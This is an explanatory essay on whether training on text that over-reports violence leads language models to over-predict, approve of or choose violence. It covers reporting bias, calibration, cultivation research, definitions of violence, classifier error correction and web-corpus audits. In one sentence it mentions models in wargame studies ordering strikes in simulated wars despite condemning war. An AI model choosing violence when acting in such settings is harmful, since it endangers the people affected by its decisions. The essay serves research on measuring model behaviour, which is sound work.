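# Does training on all written text make violence seem normal to language models, and how could we measure it?

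## What "normalising violence" could mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given an opening such as "The two brothers met outside the bar and", it computes how likely each word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Companies make them by training a neural network to predict text from an enormous collection of websites, books, news, forum threads and computer code. How often something appears in that collection is a poor guide to how often it happens, because people tend to write about events such as murders and leave out routine ones such as breakfast. In one well-known count of web text, "murdered" appears more often than "breathed". This leads to the worry that a model trained on such text will treat violence as more ordinary than it is.

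The worry runs together several claims that can be true or false separately. Pulling them apart takes some knowledge of how the training works.

### Learning to predict text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as learning to predict what comes next after the opening of a document, and compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. A continuation is either text that a model produces after an opening or text that someone supplies to measure how probable it is under the model after that opening.

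A base model has been through pretraining only. It isn't trained to be helpful, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, or with rewards for certain outputs (reinforcement learning). A base model and the assistant made from it can assign very different probabilities to the same violent continuation.

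Pretraining minimises a quantity called cross-entropy: the average, over the training text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. A case with two outcomes shows what this does. Take the opening "He walked home alone from the pub and", and suppose that only two things can follow: he gets home, or someone attacks him. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that one real walk in 10,000 ends in an attack, but one in five of the written passages with this opening does, since nobody writes up the other walks. Call the share of attacks in the text $p$ and the model's probability for an attack $q$. The average loss is

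$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative, $-p/q+(1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only where $q=p$. With $p=0.2$, the loss per passage is 1.84 for a model that gives the true rate of one in 10,000 and 0.50 for a model that gives one in five. So training pushes the model towards one in five whatever the rate in the world, because the formula doesn't include that rate.

The general version of this result comes from work on why models state falsehoods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as fitting a probability model to text, and notes that minimising cross-entropy leads to calibration. An earlier paper by the same group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Their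 argument is that if scaling the probabilities of some set of texts up or down would lower the loss, training hasn't reached its minimum, so a model flexible enough to make that correction should end up giving those texts a probability close to their actual share of the corpus. A base model's calibration is therefore measured against what people wrote, even when that calibration is perfect.

Assistants tend to lose this property. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. A possible reason, given in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. In that paper's experiment, flattening all the probabilities by a single constant largely restored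 calibration, but heavier training could distort them in ways that no constant would correct. An assistant's probability for an attack outside the pub therefore need not match how often such attacks occur in text or in the world.

### Three things the word can mean

"Normal" can mean what people commonly do or what they think one ought to do. Psychologists call these the descriptive and the prescriptive norm. A model could normalise violence in the descriptive sense by giving violent events too high a probability, or in the prescriptive sense by judging violence acceptable. It could also normalise violence in its conduct, by choosing violence when it acts or advising it when someone asks.

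Any of these can occur without the others. A crime novelist who writes about poisoners can predict how a quarrel over a will turns into a killing, and may suspect poisoning too often, but still abhors murder. A man may think duelling is an honourable way to answer an insult, yet know that nobody duels any more and never challenge anyone. A conscript may know that most people never shoot at another person and believe that it is wrong, but shoot when ordered to. Similarly, a base model might continue every quarrel with a stabbing. Another model might forecast crime rates correctly but call a revenge attack justified. A third might condemn war and then order a strike in a simulated one, as models in some wargame studies have done.

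There is some evidence that describing what people do and prescribing what they should do are separable in real models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained ("aligned") model from the same provider. They gave each model the rules and the history so far, measured its probability of "accept" versus "reject" (or the equivalent choice), and correlated that with what the person did. The base model predicted people's choices better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It still did better by about five to one when both models received identical plain-text prompts, so prompt format doesn't explain the gap. In one-shot games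 the result reversed, with post-trained models ahead by 4.1 to 1. Post-trained models also predicted better on simple lotteries and in the opening round of the long games, before there was any history to react to.

Shapira and colleagues favour the explanation that post-training moves predictions towards behaviour that people endorse, and that this makes them more accurate where people behave as they are supposed to and less accurate where people bluff and retaliate. These games involve money rather than physical violence, but a good deal of violence starts as retaliation. If the pattern carries over, an assistant could predict too few fights because its training rewarded disapproval of them, which is the opposite of the worry that training makes violence seem normal.

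*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) measures this split directly for bias between social groups. For each scenario, the benchmark records one verdict on how things are and another on how they should be, each either "equal" or "not equal". The score is the share of scenarios where the model answers "not equal" for how things are and "equal" for how they should be, minus the share where it answers the reverse. Mistral Large 3 scored +0.42 over all domains. GPT-5.5 scored −0.44 on hiring. Its factual verdict was "equal" every time, but it called for unequal treatment in 66 of 150 scenarios, so those 66 verdicts didn't come from a judgement that the groups differ. A single score for "normalising" would have hidden this, and it would hide the same kind of result for violence.

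### The argument, premise by premise

With the meanings separated, the worry can be written as an argument:

1. Written text reports violence more often than violence happens.
2. Models learn the frequencies of their text.
3. So models give violent continuations more probability than human life justifies.
4. So models treat violence as normal.

Premise 1 is empirical, and there is a good general reason to expect it to be true. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people share most of their knowledge of the world and try not to waste each other's time, so they leave trivial things unsaid and discuss unusual ones at length. The resulting gap between what happens and what gets reported is called reporting bias. But this general tendency doesn't settle every case. Newspapers cover most murders, while plenty of violence within families never appears in print.

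Premise 2, illustrated by the pub example, is a theorem only for an ideal predictor, and how close a real model comes to one is an empirical question. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colour of objects. Text is misleading on this subject because writers tend to mention unusual colours and leave out the usual ones. Earlier work had found that smaller models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 amplified this bias, but the 2022 study found that the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 overcame part of it. This is probably because word frequencies depend on context. "Green banana" may be a common phrase, but most sentences that begin "Bananas are usually" continue with "yellow", and a better predictor makes more use of the opening. The same model could therefore give a sensible answer about the murder rate and still include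 a murder in half of its short stories. Step 3 follows from the first two premises only in contexts where the text is skewed and the model reproduces the skew.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument because it moves from a frequency to an attitude, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 connects the two. *Technohybridism* (2026), a conceptual paper, rejects the connection, arguing that training registers the statistics of a language already full of norms, which is different from acquiring norms. Even without accepting all of that view, there is a difficulty, because text surrounds murders with grief, arrests, trials and outrage. A model that learns the frequencies of its text learns those too, so premise 2, if true, applies to the condemnation as well as the killing.

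*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a model that predicts a murderer's next line is simulating a character, as a novelist does, and the Assistant need not share the murderer's opinions.

But the same picture can also support step 4. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that its values come from whatever those fragments contain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with a trait, and pushing the activity along that direction makes the model show the trait. Vectors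 extracted from early pretraining checkpoints still worked on the fully post-trained model, so post-training had not erased what formed in pretraining. This doesn't establish step 4, because it shows that someone can still push the assistant towards a trait but gives little evidence of how strongly the assistant shows that trait without being pushed.

Another finding suggests that models do mix "is" with "ought", but mostly in the wrong direction for this argument. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes asking GPT-4 for the average amount of something, such as hours of television in a day, then for the ideal amount, then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a habit of giving small numbers would produce much the same score.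 Of the 36 spontaneous answers, 32 were between 2 and 6 whatever the question was, including 3.7 calories in a day, and the ideal was zero in about half the categories. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby, "glubbing", gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly hours with grades attached, and told it that glubbing was healthy, unhealthy or neither. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in each case, but its spontaneous samples shifted towards the hours with better grades. Step 4 requires the reverse effect, in which how often something appears changes how the model values it. If a model's ideal amount of violence is zero, the bias found in this study would make it sample too little violence.

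### Splitting the gap into three terms

Steps 1 to 3 are about rates, and rates can be added up. The convenient scale is log-odds: for a probability $p$, the log-odds are $\ell=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For one kind of violent event, in one set of contexts,

$$\ell_{\text{assistant}}-\ell_{\text{world}}=(\ell_{\text{text}}-\ell_{\text{world}})+(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{text}})+(\ell_{\text{assistant}}-\ell_{\text{base}}).$$

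The term $\ell_{\text{text}}-\ell_{\text{world}}$ is reporting bias, $\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{text}}$ is amplification, and $\ell_{\text{assistant}}-\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the post-training shift. Continuing the pub example with two more invented numbers, for the base model and the assistant:

| | Probability of an attack | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Text | 0.20 | −1.39 |
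| Base model | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Assistant | 0.02 | −3.89 |

In log-odds, reporting bias adds 7.82, amplification adds 0.29 and post-training subtracts 2.79, for a total error of 5.32. The assistant's odds of an attack are therefore about 200 times the true odds. As a probability, the same error would look like only two percentage points, so log-odds are the better choice for rare events.

The equation holds whatever the numbers are, since the middle quantities cancel, so it can't explain anything by itself. It is useful because most studies measure one of the three terms, and readers can mistake their results for the total. We can infer little about an assistant from a large reporting bias if post-training removes most of that bias. A total near zero could also come from a bias of +5 and a shift of −5, and the bias might well return in contexts that post-training never covered. All four rates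 have to refer to the same event in the same contexts, which is hard to arrange. Even a complete set of measurements would cover only over-prediction, not approval or conduct.

### The precedent: television and the "mean world"

Television researchers have argued over a similar chain for fifty years. George Gerbner, an American communication scholar, began by studying television violence for the national commission that followed the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. His cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television come to see the world as television presents it. Callanan and Rosenberger point out in *Cultivation Theory* that Gerbner was more concerned with viewers' picture of social reality than with whether they imitated the violence.

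*The problem of causality in cultivation research* (Rossmann and Brosius, 2004) describes the method's two stages. Gerbner counted what appeared on television and compared it with real statistics, then surveyed viewers to see whose answers were closer to what television showed. One question asked what share of the population works in fighting crime. The television answer was ten per cent and the realistic answer one per cent. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers and were also more afraid of going out alone at night. The field calls the shift in estimated frequencies a first-order effect and the shift in feelings or attitudes a second-order effect. Gerbner called the overall outlook "mean world syndrome", the sense that the world is dangerous and that other people look out for themselves and can't be trusted.

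The effect is small. Morgan and Shanahan pooled two decades of studies and found an average correlation of 0.09 between viewing and television-like answers. For social media, *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) reported a correlation of 0.123, based on 460 effect sizes from 66 samples. Squaring these correlations shows that exposure accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people's answers for television and about 1.5% for social media.

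Researchers dispute whether exposure causes even that much. Anxious people may watch more television because they stay at home, and older people are both more anxious and more likely to be watching. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, report that Doob and Macdonald found in Toronto that the link with fear disappeared once they controlled for neighbourhood crime. The effect also disappeared when Hughes and Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's surveys with demographic controls. Gerbner couldn't run the obvious experiment, because almost everyone watched television and the few who didn't were unusual in other ways.

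Jamieson and Romer got around the differences between viewers by comparing years. They coded violence in 475 hours of popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and compared its yearly changes with Gallup polls from the 25 years in which Gallup had asked about fear. In years when television was more violent, people were more afraid of walking alone at night, even with the real crime rate held constant, but they were not more likely to believe that local crime was rising. (Gallup asked whether there was more crime than a year ago, so the poll could have missed a mistaken belief about how much crime there was.) Taken at face value, the result is that people's attitude changed without a change in their estimate of how common crime was, whereas the argument about models depends on the estimate changing the attitude.

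And the attitude in question was fear, but people who think the world is full of violence and dread it have hardly come to find it acceptable. The closest thing to human evidence for step 4 comes from experiments with repeated exposure, which Rossmann and Brosius review. In one by Dolf Zillmann, people who watched large amounts of pornography over several sessions afterwards regarded rape as a less serious crime. But pornography presents what it shows as desirable, so the slant of the material may have changed their attitudes, rather than the amount they watched.

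Language models differ from television viewers in several ways, some of which make the question easier to answer. Viewers' fears can shape which programmes they watch, whereas a model's developers choose its text, so this problem doesn't arise. Developers can also train two models from scratch that differ only in how much violent text they saw, which provides the control group that Gerbner lacked. Other differences make the television findings a poor guide to the size of any effect. Viewers can check what they see on television against their own experience, while a model trained only on text has only more text to check against. Viewers also aren't asked to predict television, so they are making a mistake when their estimates drift towards what it shows. A base model that gives one in five for the walk home from the pub has done what it was trained to do. Finally, most of what Gerbner measured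 on the attitude side was fear of becoming a victim, which has no obvious counterpart in a program that can't be physically attacked.

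## What counts as violent text, and how it is counted

To compare violence on television with violence in life, Gerbner had to decide what to count. *Portraying Power Dynamics* cites his definition, which covers physical force against oneself or someone else, with or without a weapon. The World Health Organization's definition, as given in INEE's *Violence*, is wider. It includes threats and the use of "power" as well as force, and the harm can be psychological or consist of deprivation. A story about a landlord who cuts off a tenant's heating in January is not violent by Gerbner's definition but arguably is by the WHO's.

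A narrow definition of violence suits the question about models better, because researchers must compare the count with how often the same acts happen in life, and official statistics cover assaults much better than humiliation. Under a workable definition, a continuation is violent if, in the events it describes, someone intentionally uses or tries to use physical force against another person's body to hurt, kill or overpower them, without their consent.

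Violence counts if it happens in the events the text describes, whether the text is fiction or news. Figures of speech don't count, and neither do statements that something violent didn't happen. Only violence in the continuation counts, so a murder in the opening doesn't make the continuation violent.

Requiring intent excludes accidents and medical treatment. *Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation for the Modulation of Aggressive Behavior* gives the example of a surgeon, who harms the body to help the patient. Intent can be hard to establish. In *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, researchers watching young children coded forceful hitting, biting, pushing and pulling without requiring evidence that the child meant harm. Coders of text can follow the same rule when a passage describes a blow but gives no motive.

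The definition of violence used here includes a condition about agreement so that it excludes sports such as boxing. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* defines aggression as deliberate harm to someone who the aggressor believes wants to avoid it. That definition excludes surgery, because the patient wants the operation, but it would count boxing as aggression, because boxers want to avoid being punched even though both have agreed to the fight.

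The count also depends on the unit. *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media*, which the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2000, notes that some researchers count each violent act and others the average number of acts per programme. A massacre could therefore count as one violent story or as forty killings. To estimate the probability of violence, the natural unit is the whole continuation, coded as violent or not. All continuations should have the same length, since a longer one is more likely to include violence.

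### Mentioning, depicting, threatening and endorsing

A text can involve violence in at least four ways. It mentions violence if it refers to it without describing an act as it happens, and depicts violence if it does describe one. It threatens if a speaker announces an intention to hurt someone, and endorses if it approves of violence or recommends it. One passage can do several of these, so coders should answer a separate yes-or-no question for each. Some invented continuations show how the rules work:

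| Continuation | Code | Violent continuation? |
|---|---|---|
| "To the men of this village who fell, 1914–1918" | Mention | No |
| "This deadline is killing me" | None | No |
| "He dropped the champion with a left hook in the third" | Force by agreement | No |
| "The surgeon cut along the old scar" | None | No |
| "He put down the knife and said he wouldn't fight" | Mention | No |
| "Come back here and I'll break your legs" | Threat | No |
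| "They beat him senseless, and he had it coming" | Depiction, endorsement | Yes |

Some of these decisions are difficult. Many people think boxing is violent, so a study should report its results with and without sport. The memorial becomes harder to classify if it adds that the men died gloriously, because coders then have to decide whether praise for the dead is praise for the war. The man who puts down the knife shows why subject matter is a poor guide, since a model that often wrote this ending would produce texts full of weapons and quarrels in which nobody gets hurt.

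Coding endorsement also requires recording who approves of the violence, because a murderer's boast in a novel doesn't show that the novel endorses murder. What happens to the murderer afterwards is better evidence, and television researchers have coded such outcomes. The Federal Trade Commission's review reprints predictions from the National Television Violence Study that viewers would learn aggression more readily from violence that is justified or rewarded, and less readily from violence that is punished.

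### Separate scores for force, insults and exclusion

*Harmful Alcohol Use* uses "aggression" as the broader term, which includes insults and social exclusion, and "violence" only for intentional physical aggression against another person. Counting all aggression together can hide a change in violence. Suppose that 1% of a base model's continuations contain an assault and another 10% contain only an insult. If post-training doubles the assaults to 2% and cuts the insults to 8%, the combined rate falls from 11% to 10%, and the assistant looks less violent than the base model.

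Separate scores also avoid a disagreement over what the word "violence" covers. *On the Concept of Violence* (Stellato, Lancia and colleagues, 2026) used 22 deliberately divisive scenarios from an Italian radio programme, whose host had asked listeners to classify each as violence, non-violence or "depends". About 3,300 people answered each question through an online form. The researchers gave the same scenarios and options to 18 open-weight models small enough to run on a single workstation. Two never produced a valid label, which left 16.

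The totals look almost the same. People chose "violence" 72.3% of the time and models 71.9%, though models chose "non-violence" more often (18.8% against 13.8%) and "depends" less often. But the distributions differed significantly on nine of the 22 scenarios, and in both directions:

| Scenario | People answering "violence" | Models answering "violence" |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting someone in private messages | 90.7% | 50.0% |
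| Organising a group to post insults | 93.6% | 56.2% |
| Staring persistently at a stranger on a bus | 45.5% | 18.8% |
| Protesters blocking a road | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| A television host cutting off a guest who is about to call for a group's physical elimination | 27.1% | 81.2% |

Stellato and colleagues suggest that the models apply a narrower definition of violence, centred on physical force. That fits the results for the insults but not for the blocked road, where half the models answered "violence" although nobody gets hurt. For the interrupted guest, they propose that models give more weight to what the guest was about to say than to the fact that the host prevented it. This would be a serious fault in a model used to judge stories, because stories often include violence that somebody prevents.

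The models also disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.134, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual models matched the majority human answer in 18.2% to 81.8% of the 22 scenarios. The best model matched it in 18 scenarios, only one more than each of the two models that answered "violence" every time (77.3%).

The listeners were volunteers from one programme's audience, and the models were far weaker than today's best, so the percentages may not apply to people or models in general. The case for defining violence depends less on the exact percentages. If a study asks "Is this violent?" without a definition, most of these listeners would count an insult and many models wouldn't, so its results would reflect that difference as well as the texts.

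### The counting tools

People can apply the definition by hand to a few thousand texts, but comparing models with a corpus may require classifying millions. There are four common ways to automate the count.

The simplest method is a word list, which flags any text containing words such as "kill", "stab" or "shot". Anyone can inspect the list and see why a text was flagged. But it also flags the deadline example, and probably the one about the man with the knife, and it misses "He held her under until the bubbles stopped".

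Toxicity scorers are classifiers trained on people's ratings of comments. The most widely used is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition covers rudeness rather than violence, so it includes "You're a bloody idiot" but not "The sergeant shot both prisoners and went in to lunch." If post-training makes a model more courteous, its toxicity score can fall even if its characters kill each other as often as before. Perspective scores threats separately, but a threat is only one of the four codes, and Hartmann and colleagues found that later work tends to keep only the overall toxicity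 score.

The score has other problems as a measure of frequency. Jigsaw normalised it against a set of comments that was half toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of texts with that score are toxic in any real collection. The system read only the first 501 characters, so it would miss violence later in a text. Jigsaw also retrained the system without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements.

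Moderation classifiers come closer, because they have a category called "violence", but companies define it differently. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines it as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, which would include a death from cancer, and puts threats under harassment. Microsoft's *Harm categories* includes descriptions of weapons, along with bullying and intimidation, so a gun catalogue could count. OpenAI reports an area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, of 0.875 for violence and 0.637 for threatening harassment. This measure summarises performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rates at the threshold a study uses.

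Refusals can also distort comparisons between base models and assistants. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. If an assistant declines to write a stabbing scene and explains why, its refusal could therefore be counted as a violent continuation.

Finally, researchers can give a language model the definition and ask it to judge each text. It can take in the whole passage and follow rules about consent or figures of speech, which the other tools can't. However, it can confuse mentioning something with doing it. In language, philosophers call this the use-mention distinction. A person uses a hateful phrase to express hatred, but mentions it when quoting it to disagree. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on hateful or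 false statements and on replies that rebutted them. GPT-4 misclassified mention as use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked instead to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 9% of the replies, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so these rates are probably out of date, but researchers still have to measure how often their chosen model makes errors on their own texts.

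### Correcting the count

Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of violent texts that it flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of non-violent texts that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate of violent texts is $\theta$, the observed rate $r$ is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$r = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

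$$\theta=\frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way and notes that it fails when the denominator is zero, which happens when the test is as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges.

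If 100 of 10,000 texts are violent, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.61 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 61 of them, along with 99 of the 9,900 other texts. An audit of a web corpus reported this sensitivity for its detector of harmful hate and violence, and the specificity is an assumption. The classifier flags 160 texts in total, so the observed rate is 1.6%, and 62% of the flags are false alarms. The formula recovers the true rate, $(0.016+0.99-1)/(0.61+0.99-1)=0.01$.

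So the classifier overcounts violent texts even though it misses 39% of them. Lee and colleagues show that this happens whenever the true rate is below $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, which is 2.5% here. Above that rate, missed cases outnumber false alarms and the raw count is too low. If 20% of texts were violent, the same classifier would flag 13%. Raw counts would therefore show only eight times as much violence in that collection as in one where 1% of texts are violent, when the true ratio is twenty.

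The correction assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on all the texts. This is doubtful when people wrote one set and a model wrote the other. Models may produce more refusals and warnings that mention violence, while people may write more about sport. Suppose that the true rate is 1% in both sets, and that the specificity is 0.99 on human text but 0.98 on model text:

| | Human text | Model text |
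|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Observed rate | 1.60% | 2.59% |
| Corrected, using 0.99 for both | 1.00% | 2.65% |
| Corrected, using each set's own specificity | 1.00% | 1.00% |

With 10,000 texts in each set, the difference between the observed rates would easily pass a significance test. Correcting both rates with the human figure increases the error, and the model then appears to write 2.65 times as much violence as people do. On the log-odds scale, that is a false amplification of 0.99, which is more than three times the amplification in the pub example and comes entirely from a one-percentage-point difference in specificity.

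Something similar happened with real judges in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), where language models marked two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' specificity was especially low on Gemma's answers. With one calibration shared by both models, the corrected estimate from one judge put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind). Calibrating each model separately removed the confident error, but the same formula then gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler also tried another method, PPI++, which put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead of 5.

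Calibrating each set separately requires people to label a sample of human text and a sample of model text, and these samples have to be large when the events are rare. In the example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that checking 1,000 non-violent texts leaves a 95% interval of about one percentage point either side of the 1% estimate, however many texts the classifier processes. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 points either side would take about 26,000 non-violent texts. It would take less work for people to read every text that the classifier flags, which in the example is 160 human texts and 259 model texts. That would remove the false alarms from both counts and leave 61 violent texts in each. The researchers would then only have to check whether the classifier misses violence more often in one set than in the other.

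## How much violence written text contains compared with life

Measuring reporting bias requires a count of violent events as well as an accurate count of violent texts, and the two rarely share a unit. Statisticians count assaults per person per year, while researchers studying a corpus count violent pages per thousand pages, and nobody knows how many pages correspond to a year of someone's life. Researchers usually avoid this problem by comparing proportions, such as the share of all deaths that are homicides and the share of deaths people write about that are homicides.

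### Why people write about murder and not about breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) attributes the bias to two habits. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that the car they crashed was a write-off, because cars often survive crashes, but they don't mention that they owned a book after paying for it, because the listener can infer that.

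Grice's maxim explains why people rarely mention breathing, but not why they write so much about murder. A scratch on the left arm is also unusual, yet hardly anyone mentions one. People also tend to talk about whatever is interesting, however rare it is. Gordon and Van Durme regard this tendency as more psychological and social than linguistic, and journalists would call such interest newsworthiness. People write about murder for both reasons, since their audience couldn't have guessed it and wants to know about it.

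If this account is right, reporting bias should be largest for violence in peaceful settings, such as the walk home from the pub. People have less reason to report each punch in a war or a badly run prison, where fighting is routine and listeners expect it. Reporting bias does not always favour bad news. In the web text that Gordon and Van Durme used, "won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

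### What the word counts show

That web text is a collection of word sequences that Google gathered from about a trillion words of web pages around 2006. Gordon and Van Durme compared it with the output of KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims, such as "a person may blink", from books, newspapers, Wikipedia and blogs.

| Word | Occurrences in web text | Times KNEXT extracted the claim |
|---|---|---|
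| Laughed | 3,904,519 | 179,395 |
| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| Blinked | 390,692 | 21,973 |

On the web, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". In KNEXT's output, claims about breathing outnumber claims about murdering by more than two to one, and claims about blinking outnumber them too. The reversal is partly an artefact, because KNEXT discards claims about murdering that don't mention a victim. Still, the well-known comparison depends heavily on the counting method.

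Travel accidents allow a better test, because official statistics exist for them. In 2006, the United States had about 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text contained 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 600,000 of plane crashes, or 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash. These ratios are rough, since the mentions include crashes from other countries, other decades and films, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap.

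Word counts like these can't establish how much violence text contains. One notorious murder can add thousands to the count, and the counts include figures of speech and miss killings described in other words. "Murdered" is also rarer than the comparison suggests, appearing about once every 350,000 words in that web text, or once in several novels' worth of reading. And a total over the whole web doesn't show how often a murder follows any particular opening. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a full measurement would need real-world frequencies for every kind of event, and they offer their counts only as proof that the bias exists.

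### Causes of death in the news

Death is one of the few subjects with good data on real-world frequency, because officials record a cause for nearly every death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with that year's coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covered the twelve leading causes of death plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of all deaths. For each cause, the researchers searched the Media Cloud news database for articles that used relevant keywords more than once, then calculated the cause's share of the deaths and of the coverage.

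Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism made up more than half of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The three outlets' coverage differed little, despite their different politics.

We can convert these factors into the log-odds used in the three-term equation. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, out of about 2.35 million deaths in the comparison, so a factor of 18,000 implies about 12% of the coverage. Homicide caused just under 1% of the deaths, so its factor implies around 40% of the coverage.

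| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of New York Times coverage | Reporting bias in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% | −2.7 |
| Homicide | just under 1% | about 40% | about +4.2 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007% | about 12% | about +9.9 |

The figures for violence are probably too high, because the article counts include more kinds of events than the death counts. Acisu (2025), in a methodology note with the same title, lists the search terms for homicide, which include "assault", "shooting" and "domestic violence". An article about someone who survived a stabbing therefore counts as coverage of homicide, while the death statistics include only those who died. The mismatch is worse for terrorism, because the articles include coverage of terrorism in foreign conflicts, in the year of Hamas's attack on Israel, while the deaths are only those in the United States. The search terms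 for heart disease are also broad (they include "high blood pressure" and "cardiologist"), so its coverage may be overstated too.

Acisu also notes that an article could be wrongly counted because it linked to another story containing the keywords, and that some articles were counted twice because they had two web addresses. Repeating the analysis on more than 200 American news sources gave similar results, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

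The rule about repeated keywords matters more for language models than for the study's original purpose. It often removed half or more of the articles, and categories such as stroke and cancer shrank especially, mainly because obituaries mention the cause of death only once. Excluding those articles made sense for a study of what newspapers discuss at length, but obituaries are where newspapers report ordinary deaths, and models train on them too. Acisu found that including single mentions didn't change the overall picture much, so the bias would remain, though it would probably be smaller.

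The percentages are also shares of the coverage of fifteen causes of death, not of the whole newspaper. The Times could give homicide 40% of that coverage while filling most of its pages with politics, sport and recipes. So the study shows a large reporting bias in text about causes of death, but it doesn't measure how often violence comes up in text about other subjects.

### Violent subject matter on the web

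For the web as a whole, the most useful figures come from an audit by Microsoft researchers, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They took a million pages from each of three collections. Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages, while C4 and FineWeb are filtered collections that developers use for pretraining. The researchers gave GPT-4o a long prompt that sorted each page as safe, "topical" or "toxic" in five categories of harm. A topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as an encyclopedia article on riots does, and a toxic page promotes the harm. These were the results for hate and violence, which form a single category:

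| Collection | Neutral discussion | Harmful promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| FineWeb | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Neutral pages outnumber harmful ones by six to one in Common Crawl and by about twelve to one in FineWeb. If these figures are roughly right, most of the web text about violence in a model's training data describes it without recommending it. That weakens the argument that a model will learn to approve of violence because it appears often, although neutral text doesn't condemn violence either.

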